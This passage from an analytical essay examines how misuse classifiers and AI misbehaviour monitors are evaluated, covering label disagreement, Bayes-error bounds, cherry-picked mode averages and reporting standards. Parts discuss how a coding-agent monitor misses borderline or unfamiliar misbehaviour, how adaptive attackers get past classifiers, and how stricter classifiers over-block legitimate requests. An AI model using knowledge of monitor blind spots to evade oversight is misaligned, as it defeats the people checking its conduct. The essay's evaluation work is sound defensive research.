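|---|---|---|
| Only the label is wrong | 45 | 25 |
| Only the classifier is wrong | 95 | 75 |
| Both are wrong | 5 | 25 |
| Accuracy against the original labels | 86% | 90% |
| Accuracy after reviewing failures only | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy after reviewing every prompt | 90% | 90% |

Reviewing only the failures overstates accuracy by the share of prompts on which the label and the classifier were both wrong. This bias is considerable if the two tend to make the same mistakes and small otherwise. The developers could estimate it by mixing a random sample of agreements in with the failures and hiding both the label and the classifier's verdict from the reviewers. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell whether the corrected F1 of 0.953 is too high or too low, because the unreviewed failures lower it.

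The review also changed which policy the labels represent. HaloGuard learned from examples generated from its developers' policy, and the reviewers applied the same policy to decide which labels were mistakes. Some corrections are hard to dispute, such as relabelling "Write a plan for world domination" as safe, but others are choices between reasonable policies. The developers suggest that the people who labelled the test sets tended to call borderline prompts harmful, which would explain why the reviewers found so many bad labels among the misses. The same pattern would appear if HaloGuard's policy were more permissive than the policies used to label the test sets.

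The share of controversial cases, 2.9%, looks low for prompts on which a label and a capable classifier had disagreed. The policy may be detailed enough to settle nearly all of them, or reviewers who had to choose a verdict may have chosen one even when a colleague would have chosen another. Two people could review the same failures independently to distinguish between these explanations.

A reader can also use the earlier bound on F1 to calculate the highest Bayes error consistent with a reported score. Apart from luck, an F1 of at least F requires a Bayes error of at most 2θ(1 − F) / F. HaloGuard's larger model has an F1 of 0.962 on WildGuardTest, where 46% of prompts are harmful, so the Bayes error for those labels must be at most 3.6%. That is plausible for majority votes that the dataset's builders then checked, and the individual votes would help show whether it is true.

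It is also worth comparing figures within a document. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a false positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7% for the larger model in one table, but 3.5% and 9.6% in another. The larger model's advantage over the smaller one is fewer misses according to the first pair of figures, but fewer false alarms according to the second. A developer choosing between the two models would need to know which pair is correct.

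### Choosing the mode after seeing the labels

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict is an attempt to deal with disagreement openly. To create training examples for it, the developers split their data in half. On each half, they trained one model with additional safe examples and another with additional unsafe ones, then used both to label the other half. They labelled an example "controversial" if the two models disagreed about it.

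The verdict therefore marks content near the boundary that the models had learned, which people don't necessarily disagree about. For bullying comments on Instagram, a model's uncertainty was almost useless for finding the comments that labellers had disagreed on. Qwen3Guard's verdict may do better, but we would have to compare it with human votes to know.

The headline average of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model depends on using the better of strict and loose mode for each test set. With one mode throughout, the average is lower:

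| | Average F1 on seven English prompt sets |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode for each set | 90.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode throughout | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode throughout | 86.2 |

Which model ranks first depends on the choice of average. Qwen3Guard is three points ahead of PolyGuard, an earlier guard model, if it can switch modes between test sets, but slightly behind if it must use one mode throughout. HaloGuard's developers use Qwen3Guard's strict-mode figures in their comparison, so the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 in its own developers' comparison and 86.2 in HaloGuard's.

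Qwen's developers also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the "controversial" verdict, and it averages 85.8 over the seven sets. A comparable version with the verdict averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode for each set. The extra verdict therefore raised the average only when someone chose the mode for each set after seeing the scores.

The verdict is still useful. A developer who knows their policy is strict can choose strict mode in advance. One who is unsure can label a few hundred of their own items, use half of them to choose the mode, and report the score on the other half. The better-mode average is a fair estimate of what a developer could achieve by choosing the mode well for each policy, but not of what one fixed setting would achieve across all policies.

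Switching modes matters much less for the main model's replies than for prompts. On seven sets of English responses, the 8-billion-parameter model averages 83.6 in strict mode, 82.4 in loose mode and 83.9 with the better mode for each set. Qwen's developers suggest that test-set builders disagree more about prompts because some would let a borderline prompt through and rely on the main model to answer it safely, while others would block it. If so, some of the disagreement over prompts is about how a product should divide work between its safeguards rather than about harm.

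### What developers publish with new models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, includes an unusually clear example of how borderline cases affect a score. OpenAI uses a monitor to rate misbehaviour by its coding agents on a scale from 0 to 4, and people mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4. The monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model, whereas a misuse classifier looks for misbehaviour by the user, but the monitor's scores have the same weaknesses.

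On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as level 3, the monitor's recall was 97.6%. On 63 that OpenAI considered borderline for level 3, it was 69%. Recall across both groups was about 76%. A card that gave only the result for clear cases would have made the monitor look nearly perfect, while the pooled figure alone would have hidden how well it does on those cases.

The 97.6% is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from only 21 transcripts. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each, so the figure corresponds to 5 misses in 210 runs, and all five could have come from one transcript. Repeating the runs shows how consistent the monitor is but doesn't enlarge the sample of transcripts. The 69% is harder to interpret, because on a borderline transcript a rating of 2 may be as defensible as a rating of 3. The monitor rated 98.2% of these runs at level 2 or higher, so it nearly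 always detected something, and its disagreements with the labels were mostly about severity.

The same card shows how a labelling problem can look like a change in a model. On a set of difficult conversations, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that complied with OpenAI's policy on hate was 0.868, compared with 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. It kept the original score in the table and explained the problem in a note, so readers can judge for themselves. But OpenAI investigated because the score was low, as with HaloGuard's failures, and mistakes that raised a score would have been less likely to attract attention.

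OpenAI states that it chose these conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It introduced them after models had scored nearly perfectly on its older tests. Those scores meant that the older tests had become too easy to show differences between models, not that the models had stopped producing harmful content.

Anthropic's papers on its constitutional classifiers put more emphasis on how often the classifiers flag real traffic, such as the 0.05% reported for the newer system. Calculating a flag rate requires no labels, so disagreement over labels doesn't limit it. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, this rate also implies that the classifiers wrongly flag at most about 0.05% of harmless traffic. But it doesn't measure what share of the flags were correct or how much misuse got through. Measuring those requires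 someone to decide which conversations were harmful, and people disagree about borderline cases.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers who face determined attackers may consider label disagreement a minor issue, because attackers change their approach when something fails and ordinary, fixed test sets don't capture this. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in a test. If an attacker makes ten attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better. The classifier would still fail even if labellers agreed completely that every one of these requests was harmful, which would make the Bayes error zero.

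Developers' practices support this view. HaloGuard's developers argue that fixed tests stop being informative once defenders have adapted to them. They describe a weekly cycle in which outsiders spend four days trying to get past the classifier and the developers spend three days retraining it on the successful attempts. OpenAI has replaced an older test of its models' safeguards with conversations in which a simulated attacker adapts its bypass attempts over several turns, and it reports the models' worst-case results.

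Even without an attacker, a classifier can do much worse on unfamiliar behaviour. OpenAI removed the descriptions of types of misbehaviour from its monitor's instructions, one at a time, and checked whether the monitor still recognised examples of the missing type. The monitor rated 95% of the serious examples at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3, where people would normally review them. The labels hadn't changed, so disagreement between labellers can't explain the drop.

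The objection is convincing about missed attacks. For a classifier that guards against rare and very serious misuse, success against skilled attackers is probably better evidence of safety than another point of F1 on a fixed test set. An estimate of the Bayes error cannot replace testing against such attackers, because it applies only to the distribution on which the developer measured it.

It is less convincing about false alarms. Most people whose requests a classifier blocks are not attackers, and they don't change their requests to get blocked. Security students and chemists send ambiguous requests because their work is ambiguous, and a classifier that becomes stricter to stop attackers will block more of these requests. How many of those blocks count as mistakes depends on how people label the borderline requests.

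Tests with attackers also need labels. In HaloGuard's weekly cycle, a language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. This is easy when the main model refuses outright or gives complete instructions, but harder when it gives a partial answer that would help a beginner slightly and an expert not at all. Attackers also have a reason to make their requests resemble legitimate ones, which makes labellers more likely to disagree about them. A reported attack success rate of 1% could therefore become 3% if the judge counted partial help as success, even with the same attacks and classifier.

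## What an evaluation report should state

To check a claim of 98% accuracy, readers need to know how often the labellers disagreed, how many outputs were dropped before scoring and where the reference labels came from. A developer usually has these facts or could easily collect them, but readers can't work them out from the score.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological misuse, asks for some of this information. If people graded the answers, the developer should describe the graders, explain the process and state how well they agreed. If a model did the grading, the developer should say whether anyone compared it with human graders. The standard covers tests of a model's capabilities, not the classifiers that guard it, and its checklist has no item for vote splits, dropped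 items or the best achievable score. A developer who reported only a kappa would meet the requirement on agreement, but readers couldn't convert that kappa into a limit on a classifier's score without knowing how common each label was.

A report on a misuse classifier needs more:

| What to state | What readers can do with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Who labelled, under what guideline, with what context and answer options, and how votes became labels | Judge what the score measures | Writing it down |
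| The votes on each item, or how many items split each way | Calculate how often labellers disagree | Extra labels on at least some items |
| How borderline items got into the test set, and how many the developer dropped | See whether filtering made the test easier | Keeping records |
| Prevalence in the test set and in use | Judge how many flags will be mistaken in practice | Labels on a random sample of traffic |
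| The estimated limit, as an interval, for the same score and reference label as the headline result | Spot implausible scores and room for improvement | A short calculation |
| Separate results for clear and contested items | Find avoidable mistakes | At least three votes per item |
| Results under a strict and a permissive reading of the policy | See how far the score depends on the policy | One more question for labellers |

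### Who labelled, and what they could answer

Two groups of labellers can apply a label at similar rates and still disagree about individual items. Bisharat and colleagues also tested their models on EPIC, a set of texts labelled for irony. Men called 32.3% of the texts ironic and women 30.4%, but the majority of men and the majority of women gave different answers on 26% of them. Some of these reversals would happen by chance in small groups, and labelling irony is very different from labelling weapons instructions. Still, readers can learn little about whose judgement the labels represent from a report that gives only the share of items labelled harmful.

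The answer options matter as well, because a labeller may think either verdict on an output is defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when such labellers must choose one. Suppose 20% of labellers choose "harmful" for an output, and 30% of the others also consider that verdict reasonable. Then 44% of labellers (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) consider "harmful" reasonable, although only 20% chose it.

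Forced choices can also distort comparisons between classifiers. Suppose human raters judge 100 outputs to be ambiguous, meaning that either "harmful" or "harmless" would be a reasonable label, and model A also classifies them as ambiguous. When only one label is allowed, the raters choose "harmless" and model A outputs "harmful". Model A then scores zero on these outputs even though it agreed with the raters that they were ambiguous. Model B, which classifies them all as clearly harmless, gets a perfect score.

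Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual way is to pick the judge that best matches people's forced choices. The alternative is to compare "response sets", in which each rater marks every answer they find reasonable. Judges picked in the usual way performed up to 31% worse at practical jobs, such as deciding which outputs to block, than those picked using response sets.

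That figure depends on an assumption about people, because the datasets contained only forced choices and the researchers had to simulate which answers each person would have accepted. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains that they varied how often a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range from models, which differed widely. When judging whether summaries were fluent, some models would have accepted the other answer about 10% of the time and others 53%. Nobody yet knows the rate for people, so 31% is better read as a possible loss than as a typical one.

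Guerdan and colleagues say the best option is to add a "maybe" answer and tell labellers exactly when to use it. For datasets that already have forced-choice labels, they found that collecting both a forced choice and a response set (every answer the labeller considers reasonable) for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. Labellers may cost more per item, since marking every reasonable answer takes more thought than picking one, but the remedy is still cheap enough to recommend.

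The extra answers also determine the labels under the two readings of the policy. Under a strict reading, an output counts as harmful if the labeller considered "harmful" reasonable, and under a permissive reading, only if the labeller considered "harmless" unreasonable. Switching between these readings changes only the labels, whereas switching between Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes changes the classifier's verdicts.

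### Dropping contested items and sending them to people

*LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents plan long computer tasks, reports that its verdicts agreed with people's on 202 of 210 agent runs (96.19%). The total excludes six runs on which the people disagreed with one another. Including them would put agreement between 93.5% and 96.3%, depending on which answers one accepted for those six. The omission makes little difference here, and readers can work that out because the counts are available.

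A classifier in use can also leave items out by abstaining and sending them to human reviewers. In the earlier set of 1,000 outputs, suppose a classifier sends the 50 evenly split outputs to reviewers and classifies the other 950 with 100% accuracy. But labellers call 25 of the 50 evenly split outputs harmful on average, so a third of everything labelled harmful is waiting for review. A report should therefore give the share of items sent to reviewers, the share of all harmful labels that fall on those items, and whether the product blocks or releases the items in the meantime.

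Review doesn't remove the disagreement either. If the reviewers come from the same pool as the labellers and see the same text, their decisions on evenly split outputs will match a randomly drawn label half the time. The whole system's accuracy is then 97.5%, the same as without review. Reviewers can do better if they know something the labellers didn't, such as the account's history.

Bisharat and colleagues tested whether knowing where people disagree helps decide which bullying comments to send to moderators. They ranked comments in three ways and measured the model's accuracy on the comments not sent to moderators.

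| Comments sent to moderators | Ranked by the model's confidence | Ranked by labellers' actual disagreement | Ranked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77.0% | 75.0% | 77.2% |
| 50% | 79.7% | – | 82.8% |

At 30%, adding perfect knowledge of the disagreement made no clear difference. At 50% it seems to help, but Bisharat and colleagues warn that part of the gain comes from an easier test. The comments that divided labellers most also have the least reliable majority labels, so removing them raises measured accuracy even if the model's decisions on the rest are no better.

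A platform might want people to decide divisive cases even if they are no more likely than the classifier to match the majority label, because users are more likely to accept a person's decision. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained one network to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much labellers would disagree about it. Moderators choose how much predicted disagreement should trigger a review.

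Predicting disagreement directly may also find contested items better than using a model's own uncertainty, which barely beat chance on the bullying comments. A developer who relies on either method should report how many of the contested items it found.

### Comparing two classifiers on a small budget

Labelling is expensive, so a developer comparing an old classifier with a new one may have people label only the outputs that the two classify differently. This is enough to tell which is more accurate, because both get the same number of the remaining outputs right. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows, with a ten-item example, that it can fail for F1.

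In their example, classifiers A and B review ten items, four of which are harmful. Both flag the same three items and pass the same four. A flags the remaining three and B passes them, but only one of those three is harmful. The other three harmful items are therefore among the seven on which A and B agree.

| Where the other three harmful items are | F1 of A | F1 of B | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
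|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the items both passed | 0.20 | 0 | 20% | 30% |
| Among the items both flagged | 0.80 | 0.86 | 80% | 90% |

B is ahead by ten percentage points of accuracy in both cases, but A has the higher F1 in the first and B in the second. Let s be the number of harmful items that both passed and t the number that both flagged. Then:

F1 of A = 2(1 + t) / (7 + s + t)

F1 of B = 2t / (4 + s + t)

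Cross-multiplying shows that A has the higher F1 exactly when 4 + s − 2t is positive. If the total number of harmful items is unknown, s can be anything from 0 to 4 and t anything from 0 to 3, so the expression can range from −2 to 8. This range includes both positive and negative values, so the ranking is undecided.

A few more labels can settle the ranking. If one of the three items that both classifiers flagged turns out to be harmless, t is at most 2 and the expression can't fall below zero, so B can at best tie with A. When two classifiers flag the same number of items, labels on the items that only one of them flagged are enough to rank them.

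Fernández-Barrios and colleagues applied the general version of these bounds to 3,200 pairs of models, each tested on 500 cases. The tasks included detecting malware and network attacks and predicting diabetes. In the held-out data, even after they labelled every case on which the two models disagreed, either model could still be ahead by at least 0.01 F1 in about 21% of pairs. Knowing the exact prevalence reduced this to about 11%. Over all the data, labelling the disagreements took an average of 55 labels per pair. With about 20 more, the researchers could always pick a model whose F1 was at most 0.01 below the other's on that test set.

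The method assumes that every new label is correct, which is a serious weakness when evaluating misuse classifiers. Two good classifiers probably disagree mostly on borderline outputs, where another labeller might well have given the opposite answer. In the ten-item example, changing the label on one disputed item from harmless to harmful would put A ahead on accuracy. Evaluators who rank classifiers this way should report which items people labelled and collect several votes on the items that decide the result.

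### A model statement

The statement below is for an imaginary classifier that detects help with cyberattacks. Its figures are invented but consistent with one another.

> The test set contains 2,000 outputs, chosen to include many borderline cases, and the developer dropped none of them. Five security professionals from a pool of 40 labelled each output independently under the published policy. They were given the same input as the classifier, which is the whole conversation without the account's history. Each chose one verdict and could mark the other as also reasonable. The reference label for each output is one of its five verdicts, drawn at random. All five labellers agreed on 1,660 outputs. They split four to one on 220 and three to two on 120, so pairs of labellers disagreed 8% of the time. The highest expected accuracy a classifier could reach against these labels is between 91.2%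 and 96.3%, allowing for sampling error, and the highest F1 is at most 0.91. An output counts as contested if the four labellers who did not supply its reference label disagreed with one another.

| | Outputs | Labelled harmful | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 2,000 | 400 | 91.5% | 76.7% | 82.5% | 0.80 |
| Clear outputs | 1,704 | 270 | 96.0% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 0.88 |
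| Contested outputs | 296 | 130 | 65.5% | 59.2% | 69.2% | 0.64 |
| All outputs, strict reading | 2,000 | 460 | 91.5% | 83.7% | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| All outputs, permissive reading | 2,000 | 340 | 91.0% | 68.6% | 86.8% | 0.77 |
| Random sample of live traffic | 3,000 | 30 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 0.62 |

The Cover–Hart bracket converts the pairwise disagreement rate into the range for the best accuracy. This range applies only to the first row because the other rows use different outputs or labels.

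The rule in the statement sorts outputs into clear and contested without counting the vote that supplies the reference label. If that vote counted, every output on which that labeller was the only dissenter would be contested, and the clear group would look easier than it is. About 44 outputs should be of this kind, a fifth of the 220 that split four to one. The rule keeps them in the clear group, where even a classifier that always sided with the other four labellers would be marked wrong on them.

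The last row shows how much results on live traffic differ from those on the test. Half of the flags on live traffic are mistaken, although accuracy is 99%. The recall of 80% is based on only 30 harmful outputs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. Narrowing that interval would take many more labels, because only 1 in 100 sampled outputs is harmful.

### Objections

Publishing a limit could give developers an excuse for a poor classifier. In the example, the classifier's accuracy of 91.5% is inside the range for the best accuracy, but that doesn't show that the classifier can't be improved. The Bayes error could be as low as 3.7%, in which case disagreement would account for only about 75 of the classifier's 170 errors. The clear outputs are more informative, because the classifier made 68 errors on them, about 24 more than one that always sided with the other four labellers,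 and the developer can examine those errors to see what went wrong.

A developer could still make the limit more lenient by writing a vague guideline or hiring careless labellers, since both increase disagreement. The report should therefore describe the full labelling process as well as give the interval.

Bisharat and colleagues show that publishing a limit can make a model's shortcomings easier to see. They scored models by the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of votes for each severity level. Five votes are only a sample, so even a model that knew the exact split in the whole pool would score about 0.069 on average. Their best model scored 0.136. They add that the limit may be higher for a model that sees only the text, so some of the gap between the two scores may be impossible to close.

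A stronger objection is that collecting several labels per item takes money and time, though how much depends on who labels. Bisharat and colleagues' crowd workers earned 4.2 cents per comment. At that rate, five labels on each of 2,000 comments would cost $420. Experts who rated dangerous scientific responses for Li and colleagues needed almost an hour and a half per response, so five ratings on each of 2,000 outputs would take about 15,000 hours.

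Few developers would pay for that, but they don't need many labels for every output. A second expert label on a random 300 outputs would take about 450 hours. If the two experts disagreed on 8% of them, the Bayes error would be between about 2.5% and 11%, allowing for sampling error. Even that wide range would cast doubt on a claim of 99% accuracy against single expert labels. More labels per output are useful when the developer wants to know how people split on particular outputs. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite advice to use at least 12 to 15 labellers per item for this kind of subjective task.

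Some outputs are too dangerous to publish or to show to many labellers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, whose statement the developer then includes in the report. For a misuse classifier, the third party could read the outputs and check a sample of the labels. The public report could still give the vote counts, which reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. Even with this arrangement, few people are qualified and cleared to label such texts, so limits for the most serious harms will probably be estimated from the labels of small panels.

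A few developers reject agreement figures altogether, as Wróbel and colleagues did for Bielik Guard. They treat safety as a matter of social consensus, not objective truth, and argue that the percentage of raters who put a text in a category already shows how much consensus there is. In their view, a text is clear if nearly all or nearly none of the raters put it in the category, and ambiguous if 40–60% do.

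There is good reason to publish the vote split for each text, because the splits contain more information than a kappa. If k of m raters put a text in a category, the share of pairs of raters who disagree about it is 2k(m − k) / (m(m − 1)). With eight raters, that is 25% if one dissents and 57% if they split evenly. The average of this share over all texts is the disagreement rate.

Predicting percentages doesn't avoid the limit either. Wróbel and colleagues report a root mean square error of 0.122 between their larger model's predictions and the observed shares. This measure needs no cut-off between harmful and harmless. But if people are evenly split on a text, the share among eight raters varies with a standard deviation of about 0.18. On such texts, even a model that predicted exactly 50% would typically miss the observed share by that much.
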